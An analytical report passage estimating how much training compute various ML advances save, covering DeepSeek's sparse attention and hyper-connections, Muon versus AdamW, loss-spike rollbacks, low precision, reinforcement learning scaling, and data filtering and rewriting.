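Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. In Ant Group's dense model, these comparisons make up at most 14% of the operations at 4,000 tokens, but 73% at 64,000 and 98% at a million. Even if a new design removed them with no loss of quality, the training multiplier would be only about 1.17 at 4,000 tokens, compared with about 3.7 at 64,000. Sparse attention, in which each token looks at only a selection of earlier ones, can therefore save much training compute only if the lab trains on long texts.

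When a finished model serves users, it generates one token at a time and stores a record of every earlier token, called the key-value cache, to avoid repeating work. This cache takes up memory that could otherwise serve more users. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention cut V2's memory use by compressing the cache. During training, the model processes all the tokens of a text at once and doesn't need the cache, so the memory saving is weak evidence that DeepSeek trains efficiently.

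DeepSeek-V4 goes further with two kinds of layer that mostly alternate. One kind compresses every 4 tokens into one cache entry, and each new token attends to only the 512 or 1,024 most relevant entries. The other compresses every 128 tokens into one entry, and each new token attends to all the entries. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek estimates that at a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2. For the smaller V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. All four figures are for serving at the longest context, where the new design helps most.

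The saving in training is harder to estimate. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then 16,000, 64,000 and a million. V4-Flash used dense attention for the first trillion of its 32 trillion tokens, and sparse attention from the 64,000-token stage onward. Full attention on sequences that long would have taken a lot of compute. But DeepSeek packs several documents into one sequence and prevents tokens from attending across document boundaries, so full attention would often have covered far fewer than 64,000 tokens. A lab with standard attention could also train mostly on short sequences and lengthen them near the end. DeepSeek gives no figure for the training compute that its design saved.

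Public discussion often doesn't distinguish savings in training from savings in serving. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, as saying that Chinese labs had cut the complexity of attention calculations "by an order of magnitude". DeepSeek's serving figures at a million tokens are consistent with that. The article gives no measurement and doesn't specify whether the claim concerns training or serving, so the claim can't be converted into a training multiplier.

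Other designs, such as Kimi Delta Attention from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, replace most attention layers with a fixed-size running memory, whose compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. *Complex KDA* (2026) fits scaling curves to several of these designs, using models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. At small scales, the designs' advantage over the standard transformer shrank when models were trained on far more tokens than the compute-optimal number. The fitted exponents didn't clearly show this decline. Labs often train small models for that long because small models are cheaper to serve, so a gain measured at the compute-optimal point may overstate what labs would get in practice.

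### Connections between layers

In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum that is passed to the next layer. This residual connection keeps very deep networks trainable, but every layer has to read from the same sum. Hyper-connections widen it into several parallel streams and mix them using learned weights. The mixing can make training unstable, because activations may grow as they pass through many layers.

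To keep mixing from amplifying the signal, DeepSeek required the mixing weights to be non-negative and each row and column of the weight table to add up to 1. *mHC* (2025) tests this with an ablation, which changes one component and leaves the rest alone. At 27 billion parameters, the model with restricted hyper-connections finished with a loss 0.021 lower than the baseline. It averaged 57.6 on eight benchmarks, compared with 53.1 for the baseline, and its training was more stable than with unrestricted hyper-connections.

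On the re-fitted curve for dense models, a 0.021-nat reduction in loss corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.5 where the baseline's reducible loss is 0.3 nats, and about 2.2 where it is 0.16 nats. The larger figure assumes that the reduction stays at 0.021 nats as the model improves, which a single comparison can't establish. Even a multiplier of 1.5 would be a substantial gain for a change that adds few operations.

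Moonshot AI takes a different approach with attention residuals, in which each layer reads a weighted mix of earlier layers' outputs, with weights it computes itself, instead of one fixed sum. To save memory, layers can be grouped into blocks, so that later layers weight the blocks instead of individual layers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model groups its 93 layers into 8 blocks, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports tests of the block version on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, where it lowered loss by about 0.017 and raised scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 4.9 points. On the same curve, that reduction in loss is worth about a 1.4-fold gain in compute where the reducible loss is 0.3 nats. This result carries extra weight because it comes from a second team, which had less reason to favour the idea.

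The DeepSeek-V4 models use the restricted hyper-connections with four streams, but the chapters of *DeepSeek-V4* on architecture and pretraining compare only whole models, with no ablation of the connections or the new attention. V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, scores higher than V3.2, with 37 billion, on 17 of 24 benchmarks before post-training. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training together, so the comparison supports a combined gain but doesn't show how much of it is architectural. The active parameter counts don't give a compute ratio either, because compute also depends on the number of training tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which covers a later model with further changes to attention and connections, likewise claims better intelligence and cheaper serving for the model as a whole.

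### Checks on a claimed gain

Comparing two architectures on the same tokens avoids mistaking the effect of better data for that of better architecture. But the number of tokens has to suit both. Mixture-of-experts models do best with fewer active parameters and more tokens than dense models, so a small fixed dataset can leave them undertrained. Tian and colleagues think this explains why Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models fades beyond a certain size. In 2024, Ludziejewski and colleagues found savings of more than tenfold, using the same hyperparameters in every experiment and a sparser basic design. The size of the saving depends on the set-up, so a multiplier for mixture-of-experts models in general means little.

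The compute per token should also be equal, or the comparison should correct for the difference. Counting active parameters isn't enough, as Ling-mini-beta's attention shows. Counting operations also misses some of what a lab pays for, which Tian and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. A mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts over many chips, and each token must be sent to its experts and back. If the connections are slow, the chips sit idle, and the saving in chip hours is smaller than the saving in FLOP.

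*DeepSeek-V4* calculates how fast the connections must be. In a model of width h with experts of width d, sending one token to one expert involves 6hd operations and 3h bytes of traffic, or 2d operations per byte. For V4-Pro, that is 6,144. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second therefore needs a connection of about 163 gigabytes per second for the traffic to add no time to the computation. This works only if the software sends data and computes at the same time. DeepSeek's software, which does this, ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives on general serving workloads. A competitor who copied the architecture without comparable software could save as many operations as DeepSeek but not as much time.

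Extra memory use is also easy to miss. Ling-mini-beta has nearly three times as many total parameters to store as the dense model it was meant to match. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* explains that a simple implementation of full attention residuals has to keep three times as much intermediate data during training, although the block version avoids this. DeepSeek's wider connections need more memory and more traffic between chips, and even after optimisation they lengthen the training stage they affect by 6.7%. If the whole run slowed down by that much, a 1.5-fold gain in operations would be about a 1.4-fold gain in chip hours.

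An architecture change that helps at one model size may not help at another. *Review Residuals* (2026) studies a connection that can adjust each layer's update before adding it to the running sum. It did worse than the standard connection in models of 60 million parameters, but its loss was about 0.016 nats lower at 1 billion. A lab that tested only small models would have rejected it. The evidence for it is still weak, since the result at 1 billion parameters comes from three repeats and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.07).

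An average over several model sizes can hide the same problem. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) compares standard connections, DeepSeek's connections, attention residuals and a combination of the last two at four sizes, with equal training tokens at each size. It calculates each design's compute multiplier over the standard one at equal loss, then averages it over the four sizes. An average of 1.3 could come from a steady gain or from one that falls from 1.6 to 1.0 as model size increases, and the four separate values are needed to tell which.

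### Closed architectures

The leading American labs publish little about the architecture of their best models, so researchers can compare DeepSeek's design only with a dense model or another open design. A design six times as efficient as a dense baseline could be level with OpenAI's or well behind it.

Closed labs can also read everything that DeepSeek publishes and adopt any change that works, so open architectural results are better evidence of how good a closed lab's design could be than of whether DeepSeek is ahead. However, in ChinaTalk's translation, Liang said that replication takes time and money even though there are no secrets in technology, and that a dedicated team needed months to get multi-head latent attention to work.

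Liang's twofold figure for structure and training dynamics is plausible on this evidence but can't be confirmed. DeepSeek already used mixture-of-experts in V2, before the interview, so the switch from dense to sparse models can't explain a gap between DeepSeek and frontier labs abroad. That gap would have had to come from better-chosen experts, better connections, something unpublished, or the training process. For a Chinese lab that had copied the dense Llama design, twofold could even have been too low if the frontier labs were already using efficient mixture-of-experts models.

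## Estimating the part due to training dynamics

Training dynamics covers how a lab sets and updates a model's parameters. It includes their starting values, the optimiser (the rule that turns the model's errors into updates) and the methods that keep the run stable. These choices affect how low a loss a given architecture reaches on a given number of tokens, but they don't show in the architecture of the finished model.

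Liang reasonably put structure and training dynamics into one factor, because a new structure often trains well only with new settings. In a model that sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, the average expert processes about 3% of the tokens in each batch, while the attention layers process all of them. A batch size that suited a dense model can therefore be too small for the experts. Structure can also make part of the optimiser unnecessary. The attention layers in *DeepSeek-V4* normalise their inputs, which stops attention scores from exploding, so DeepSeek could leave out a clipping step called QK-Clip. With *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, it changed the optimiser again to fit the new design.

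### Settings that waste compute

If the learning rate is too low, the model learns too little before the tokens run out, and if it is too high, the updates overshoot and the run can fail. Labs usually raise it over the first steps (the warm-up) and lower it towards the end. Wen and colleagues took a widely copied recipe from GPT-3, changed only the learning rate, and trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. A badly chosen learning rate can thus have as large an effect as Liang's whole factor for structure and dynamics, although a serious lab would probably notice an error of that size. Smaller errors are easier to miss. In one of Wen and colleagues' tuning runs, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263, which is worth about 14% of the compute on the re-fitted curve.

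The optimiser works from the gradient, which gives the direction in which each parameter should move to reduce the loss. A larger batch averages the gradient over more text, so it is less noisy, and the lab can spread the work over more chips. Up to the "critical batch size", doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates and costs few extra tokens. Beyond it, the additional text in each update adds little, and the lab needs more tokens in total. The learning rate should change with the batch too. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a study from NVIDIA, derive a common rule by keeping the random variation of each update constant. For a learning rate η and a batch size B, the new learning rate is

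$$\eta' = \eta\sqrt{\frac{B'}{B}}$$

A batch four times as large needs twice the learning rate. The critical batch size grows as the loss falls, so the NVIDIA team started its large-batch runs at 2 million tokens per update and doubled the batch size in stages.

Initialisation means choosing the random starting values of the parameters. Each layer multiplies the signal it receives, so the signal grows from layer to layer if the values are spread too widely and fades if they are spread too narrowly. A common choice is a standard deviation of one over the square root of the number of inputs, which is 1/64 for a layer with 4,096 inputs.

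The best learning rate often shifts with model size as well, and searching for it with full-size runs would take more compute than any lab can spare. One solution is μTransfer, a set of rules from 2021 for scaling the settings with model width, so that values tuned on a narrow model also work on a wide one. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) extends the idea to the newer optimiser Muon. This approach can save a lot of compute, but tuning still uses some. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) describes a procedure that leaves more than 20% of the total compute for the final run, so tuning could still use nearly four times as much compute as that run.

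### What Muon does to an update

AdamW has been the standard optimiser for years. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Leaving out some small corrections, it moves the parameter by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

The division makes the steps similar in length for parameters with large and small gradients. AdamW updates each parameter separately, although most parameters belong to matrices (large tables of numbers) that act as a unit.

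Muon works on a whole matrix at once. It averages the gradients into a matrix M, which can be broken down into a set of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value:

$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top} \quad\longrightarrow\quad UV^{\top}$$

The strengths are in Σ, and Muon drops them so that every direction counts about equally. If M has one direction of strength 10 and another of strength 0.1, an update along M would move the weight matrix a hundred times as far in the first direction as in the second. Muon moves it about equally far in both, so the model also learns from weak directions that would otherwise have little effect next to a few dominant ones. Computing the exact breakdown would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Labs usually keep AdamW for parameters that don't suit this method, such as the embedding table that turns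 tokens into numbers.

### Half the compute, or a tenth less?

Moonshot AI made the strongest claim for Muon in February 2025. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five dense models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters using each optimiser, AdamW and Muon. They chose AdamW's settings by grid search and reused them for Muon, rescaling Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's. Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the FLOP, a compute multiplier of about 1.9.

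The multiplier can be checked against Moonshot's fitted curves, which give a loss of 2.506 × C<sup>−0.052</sup> for Muon and 2.608 × C<sup>−0.054</sup> for AdamW. If C is in petaFLOP/s-days (8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations each), a unit that gives plausible losses, the multiplier is about 2.3 at the smallest model's compute budget and 2.0 at the largest's. The gain shrinks with scale even in Moonshot's fit, because AdamW's curve is slightly steeper. Extended to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the curves give a multiplier between 1.3 and 1.8, depending on how the exponents were rounded, but that is far beyond the data and the curves have no minimum loss.

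Seven months later, Wen and colleagues at Stanford published a much more careful comparison of AdamW with ten other optimisers. The models had 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, and each size trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. For the smaller models, the team varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. It then fitted formulas to the best settings and used the formulas to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. To check the formulas, it ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one found.

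For each optimiser, the team calculated how many times as many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss. At a fixed model size, this is also the ratio of compute. Because the gain is measured in tokens, some people might count it under data. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The speedup from the best ones, including Muon, fell from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. One passage of the paper gives 1.3 for Muon at the smallest size, so its decline may be a little smaller. At 1.2 billion parameters and the longest training, the Muon model averaged 66.98 on ten benchmarks and the AdamW model averaged 67.15. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

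A weak AdamW baseline is the more likely reason that Moonshot found a larger gain than the Stanford team, even though Moonshot searched for good settings. Reusing AdamW's settings for Muon can't explain the larger gain, because it could only have held Muon back. Moonshot's learning rate for the 545-million-parameter model was about 0.0009, while the Stanford team generally found the best values at 520 million parameters to be between 0.004 and 0.008. The Stanford models were narrower and deeper, so the values aren't directly comparable, but Stanford's were four to nine times higher. Moonshot also used batches of 0.8 to 2.1 million tokens, larger than the half a million in Stanford's worked example for AdamW, and larger batches tend to favour Muon. A separate study by Semenov and colleagues found that other optimisers beat Muon when batches were very small.

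Later results from small models either fall between these two or repeat one of them. *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon needed 48% to 52% of AdamW's FLOP, but it transferred settings between the optimisers, as Moonshot had, so it may have the same weakness. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* found that Muon needed 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW, a multiplier of 1.11 to 1.18.

The decline with size may come from the settings. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found a steady gain of nearly 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they scaled the learning rate and weight decay correctly with model size. With the wrong scaling, the gain vanished quickly. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, a follow-up by much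 of the Stanford team, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. For many weight matrices, the important factor is how fast their direction changes, which depends on the length of the update relative to the length of the matrix. Weight decay controls this only indirectly, so the team fixed both lengths instead. At 1.2 billion parameters, this raised Muon's gain over AdamW from about 10% to between 20% and 30%. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) also found that a different weight decay sped Muon up, generally more in larger models, though the paper's largest run was far below frontier scale.

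The follow-up also includes a pair of runs with 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens. Muon with fixed lengths finished with a loss 0.04 nats below AdamW's, which would correspond to about a twofold gain on the re-fitted curve. But the researchers chose the settings of both runs by hand, and the gain is so much larger than in the tuned comparison that AdamW's settings may well have been poor.

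Khona and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters on 3 trillion tokens, and another with 8 billion active on 1 trillion, using about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for each run. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW on both models. With equal batch sizes, the smaller model scored 58.2 with Muon and 54.5 with AdamW on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the two optimisers tied on coding. This is evidence against the idea that Muon's advantage disappears above a few billion parameters. However, the team doesn't give a compute multiplier, and it transferred the learning rates instead of tuning them for each optimiser.

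The same study found that AdamW got worse as the batch grew, while Muon and SOAP, a related optimiser, still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens. Muon's multiplier therefore depends on how many chips a lab wants to use at once, and may be larger for a lab with a huge cluster than for a challenger with a small one. DeepSeek uses Muon for most of V4 and cites faster convergence and better stability, but gives no number either.

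Moving from a well-tuned AdamW to a well-tuned Muon gives a lab an estimated multiplier of 1.1 to 1.4, with Moonshot's 1.9 as an upper limit. The estimated range is well below Liang's factor of two. Liang gave his figure seven months before Moonshot showed that Muon worked in a large run, so the optimiser was probably a small part of the gap he had in mind, unless the foreign labs secretly had something similar.

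### Tokens saved and time saved

Muon's extra matrix operations take time, and how much depends on the software. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small models, both at equal data and at equal training time. Muon did better in every comparison at equal data, but AdamW did better on language models at equal time, because a basic implementation of Muon took up more than half of the training time.

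Large models spend a much smaller share of their time in the optimiser if the software divides the work well. Moonshot puts the usual share at 1% to 3%, and NVIDIA, which sells the chips, reports only a very small slowdown on Moonshot's Kimi K2 model. In theory, Muon would add 0.5% to a run like the one for Llama 3 405B. However, *Dion* (2025) shows that the distributed software of early 2025 made many chips repeat the same calculation, adding around 24 seconds to each update. Processing the Llama run's batch of 16 million tokens takes about 6 seconds on 16,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, so a lab using such software would finish much later even though it needed fewer tokens.

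### Loss spikes and rollbacks

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. AdamW can cause one because its average v follows the gradients with a delay. When conditions change quickly, AdamW divides by an outdated number and its updates can be too large. *COPUS* (2026) traces spikes at changes of batch size to this delay, and *K2-V2* (2025) lists the delay, along with aggressive learning rates, as a frequent cause. SOAP has a similar weakness. When the NVIDIA team ran it with outdated gradient statistics, a 621-million-parameter model recovered from the resulting swings, but an 8-billion-parameter one did not. *Musec* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2026) describes loss spikes with Muon as well, along with weights that keep growing.

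Many spikes are harmless. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), from Ant Group's Ling team, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores down to nearly random levels. The team skips the affected update and feeds the same text in again later. After a wide spike, a lab usually has to roll back to a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) and repeat the steps since then. Google did this about 20 times for PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. Each time, it went back to about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the text that had set it off. But in the experiments of *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping text only delayed the next spike, because the instability was in the parameters and the optimiser's averages.

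*K2-Horizon* (2026), a recent open project, includes the training log of a model with 375 billion parameters. The team went back to an older checkpoint 40 times, not counting routine restarts from the latest one. Near step 200,520, the monitoring software restarted the run more than 40 times from the same checkpoint, and the same problem recurred. The run got past it only when restarted from a checkpoint 500 steps older.

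A run the size of Chinchilla's uses 5.76 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If it needs 100,000 steps, and 10% of all the steps the lab performs end up on discarded branches, the lab has to perform about 111,000 steps to keep 100,000. That raises the compute to 6.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a multiplier of 1.11 relative to a lab with no rollbacks. If the lab can't extend its compute budget, it loses a tenth of its useful compute instead, and its final reducible loss is about 2% higher, which is 0.003 nats at this scale.

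The loss is greater in chip hours, because chips stand idle during a restart. At 40% utilisation, the clean run takes 400,000 chip hours and the troubled one 444,000. If the troubled run uses 2,000 chips and each of its 20 restarts takes half an hour, that adds another 20,000 hours and brings the multiplier in chip hours to 1.16. But a run that loses 10% is a bad one. Twenty rollbacks of 100 steps, as with PaLM, would waste only 2% of a run this long. Outsiders who calculate compute as 6ND from the published token count miss the discarded steps.

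### Low precision

Labs long used 16 or 32 bits to store each number in training, and they now do much of the work with 8 and sometimes 4. Using fewer bits doesn't change the count of 6ND operations, but a chip can do more of them per second and has less data to move. Nvidia's recent chips have twice the peak rate at 8 bits that they have at 16.

Suppose the 400,000-hour run spends 80% of its time on operations that run twice as fast when moved to 8 bits. The other 20% stays at higher precision to protect accuracy. The run then takes 160,000 + 80,000 = 240,000 chip hours. This cuts chip time by a factor of 1.7 but doesn't reduce FLOP. If the rounding errors raise the loss, the lab needs more tokens to make up for it, so its multiplier in FLOP is slightly worse than that of a lab that stayed at 16 bits.

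Precision also interacts with the optimiser. In Moonshot's early tests of Muon without weight decay, the model's weights and layer outputs grew too large for a 16-bit format to represent accurately. Khona and colleagues found that Muon kept its advantage in an 8-bit format.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, labs improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to problems with checkable solutions, a program scores them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Researchers measure progress by the pass rate, which is the share of answers that are correct. Loss on held-out text doesn't measure this progress, because the aim is to solve more problems, not to predict ordinary text better.

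Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU hours on finding out how the pass rate R grows with the compute C. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R<sub>0</sub> is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the recipe approaches with unlimited compute. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the fitted curve closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

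Some settings, such as the order of the problems and how the loss is averaged over answers, mainly change how fast a model approaches the ceiling. Others, such as numerical precision, change the ceiling itself. Reinforcement learning normally uses one program to write the answers and another to update the model, and small rounding differences between them distort the updates. Computing the final layer in 32 bits in both programs raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

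When two recipes have different ceilings, no single compute multiplier describes the gap between them, because the multiplier depends on the target pass rate. An example with those two ceilings and otherwise invented values shows this. Both recipes start at a pass rate of 0.30, with B = 1 and the same C<sub>mid</sub>. The recipe with the lower ceiling needs 1.75 times as much compute as the other to reach 0.40, 2.3 times as much to reach 0.45 and 5.5 times as much to reach 0.50. It can't reach 0.55 with any amount of compute.

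The published curves also measure compute in GPU hours, which mixes training efficiency with how fully the hardware is used. One of the team's large gains came from generating answers and updating the model at the same time, which mostly reduces idle time. Forecasts are also less reliable outside mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) predicted mathematics results well up to twice the compute used for the fit, but results in coding and planning were noisier.

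The amount of compute that reinforcement learning needs depends heavily on the starting model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger mixture-of-experts model in the same study matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A comparison of two labs' recipes would have to start from the same pretrained model, because otherwise a lead in pretraining would look like a lead in reinforcement learning.

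This probably had little effect on Liang's estimate. DeepSeek's first big reasoning model, R1-Zero, came out half a year after the interview, and its reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU hours, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. The share has grown quickly since then. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, so a multiplier based on pretraining loss now leaves out more of the difference between two labs.

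## Estimating the part due to data, including data taken from rival models

Liang attributed the other half of his fourfold gap to data efficiency. The phrase can mean choosing, mixing or rewriting text so that the model learns more from each token, training in a way that extracts more from the same text, or going through the text several times so that less of it is needed. A lab can do well on one of these and badly on another.

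| Meaning of data efficiency | What researchers hold fixed | What they measure | Effect on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tokens | Model and training recipe | Tokens needed to reach a given benchmark score | Falls |
| More learning from the same text | The text | How much more text an ordinary recipe would need for the same loss | Often rises steeply |
| Repetition | Model and number of tokens processed | How many fresh tokens a repeated token is worth | Rises somewhat, because repeated tokens are worth less |

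Only better tokens clearly give a compute multiplier in Liang's sense. The other two mainly help a lab that is running out of good text.

Comparing losses works only when both labs train on text from the same source. Otherwise a lab can lower its training loss just by removing text that is hard to predict, and a shared test text may resemble one lab's data more than the other's. Researchers who study data therefore mostly compare benchmark scores.

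### Filtering and mixing

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a testbed that varied only the data, fixing the model, the settings and the number of training tokens at each of five scales. The scales ran from 412 million parameters and 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to 6.9 billion parameters and 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The text came from a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team ran 416 experiments and scored the models on up to 53 tasks. The main score, Core, is an average over 22 of these tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

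The best filter was a simple word-based classifier. The team trained it to distinguish random web pages from a set of good examples, then kept the 10% of pages most like the good examples. When those examples were instructions and answers from a public dataset plus popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 41.0. When they were Wikipedia pages, it scored 35.7. Keeping 20% of the pages instead of 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

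At 1.4 billion parameters, a better program for extracting text from web pages also raised the score from 20.7 to at least 24.1. Adding Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers helped models trained on weaker web text, but it lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9 when the web text was already well filtered. Whether these sources help a lab can therefore depend on how well it filters its web text.

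The results of data experiments on small models also seem to carry over well to larger ones. Across ten datasets, scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at the smallest scale and 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion parameters. A lab can use small runs to find out which dataset is better, but the size of the advantage may change with scale.

How large is that advantage in compute? The cleanest evidence in the paper is a comparison with FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered public dataset. Li and colleagues trained models of the same size on each dataset, with 0.14 and 0.28 trillion tokens:

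| Dataset | Training tokens | Core | MMLU | Average of all 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 trillion | 38.7 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3 | 24.5 |
| The team's own dataset | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3 | 25.0 |
| The team's own dataset | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8 | 31.8 |

With half the tokens, the team's dataset beat FineWeb-Edu on every measure. If FineWeb-Edu's scores kept rising by the same amount with each doubling of tokens, the multiplier would be about 2.1 on MMLU, 2.3 on all tasks and 3.2 on Core. The MMLU figure is uncertain because a score of 26.3% is close to guessing, and the team couldn't do enough repeat runs to study random variation. Still, two competent teams both filtered web text and produced datasets that differed at least twofold in the tokens needed. The paper came out a month before Liang's interview, so a twofold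 gap in data between two serious labs was quite plausible at the time.

The paper's headline figure is much larger. A model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less training compute. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, which uses extra compute in training to get a model that needs less compute to serve. If both models had used equally good text, the formula re-fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues would give Llama a reducible loss of about 0.205 nats and the other model about 0.242. Models that balance parameters and tokens well need only 2.6 times the compute to close a gap of that size. About 2.6 is therefore a fairer estimate of the gain from better data, though it extrapolates the formula beyond the runs used to fit it and counts any difference in training recipe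 as data. Llama also scored slightly higher on MMLU, with 66.2% against 63.7%.

Any such multiplier depends on the tests used to measure it. Li and colleagues' models were weaker at code and mathematics than at general language tasks, so a comparison on those subjects would have given a smaller figure. The filter's examples of good text were also questions and answers, much like the benchmarks. Contamination doesn't seem to explain the gain, since removing text that overlapped with MMLU questions didn't lower the MMLU score.

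### Rewriting

Labs can also have a language model rewrite web pages as summaries, lessons or questions and answers. Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) tested this at DatologyAI in *BeyondWeb*. The company sells BeyondWeb as part of its data curation platform, so it had an interest in a large result.

The team trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model needed 23.2 billion tokens of BeyondWeb data to match the average score on 14 benchmarks of a model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a public web dataset, a 7.7-fold reduction. It needed 66.2 billion tokens to match a model trained on 180 billion tokens from the rewritten part of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, a 2.7-fold reduction.

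The larger figure is weak evidence of a gap between labs, because the team chose RedPajama as a baseline with very little curation, and no serious competitor trains on such text today. The 2.7-fold saving is more relevant, since it compares two elaborate rewriting methods. However, part of that saving may come from better source pages rather than from rewriting, because BeyondWeb starts from a high-quality selection of the web text that Li and colleagues published.

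DatologyAI counted only training tokens, but rewriting text also takes compute. Suppose 40% of the training tokens are rewritten, as in the competing mixtures, and each rewritten page is as long as the original. At the usual 2N operations for each token read or written, a 3-billion-parameter rewriter adds 10% to the compute of the 23.2-billion-token run, and the 7.7-fold saving falls to about 7. With an 8-billion-parameter rewriter, it falls to about 6. A lab that reuses the text for several models can spread the extra compute across them, but a small lab that trains one model can't.

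A second set of experiments separates some of the causes. Each one trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion good web tokens, used twice | 45.5 |
| 20 billion different web tokens | 46.2 |
| 10 billion web tokens plus continuations written by a model | 46.2 |
| Good web text plus rewritten poor web text | 48.6 |
| Good web text plus a rewritten version of the same text | 49.2 |
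| BeyondWeb | 50.4 |

Rewriting good text worked better than adding new text of ordinary quality, even though it brought in no new source pages. The rewriter didn't have to be very capable. Data from a 3-billion-parameter rewriter led to a score of 48.8, compared with 49.2 for data from an 8-billion-parameter one. Among four rewriters from different families, the one that scored lowest on benchmarks produced the best training data. So access to a much stronger model seems to give little advantage for pretraining text, at least in models of this size.

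The rewriting models were trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so they could add knowledge that wasn't in the pages they rewrote. The team acknowledges this about its continuation experiment. Some of the apparent gain from making better use of a fixed supply of text may therefore come from knowledge gained in someone else's training run.

### More learning from the same text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* asks how good a model can get when the text is fixed and compute is free. The Stanford researchers limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text. They measured data efficiency by finding the amount of text D′ with which an ordinary recipe would match the result that a new recipe reaches with D tokens:

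$$\text{data efficiency} = \frac{D'}{D}$$

With the ordinary recipe, the researchers repeated the text and enlarged the model until the loss stopped falling, at about 3.75 nats. Raising weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual value let them use larger models without overfitting (fitting the training text so closely that predictions on new text get worse). The best regularised model they trained was 2.09 times as data efficient as the ordinary recipe, and they estimated 2.29 times for an infinitely large one.

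Ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions, produced a larger gain. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each was 3.75 times as data efficient as the ordinary recipe. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is for infinitely many infinitely large models, so it depends on extrapolating a curve fitted to the end points of other fitted curves.

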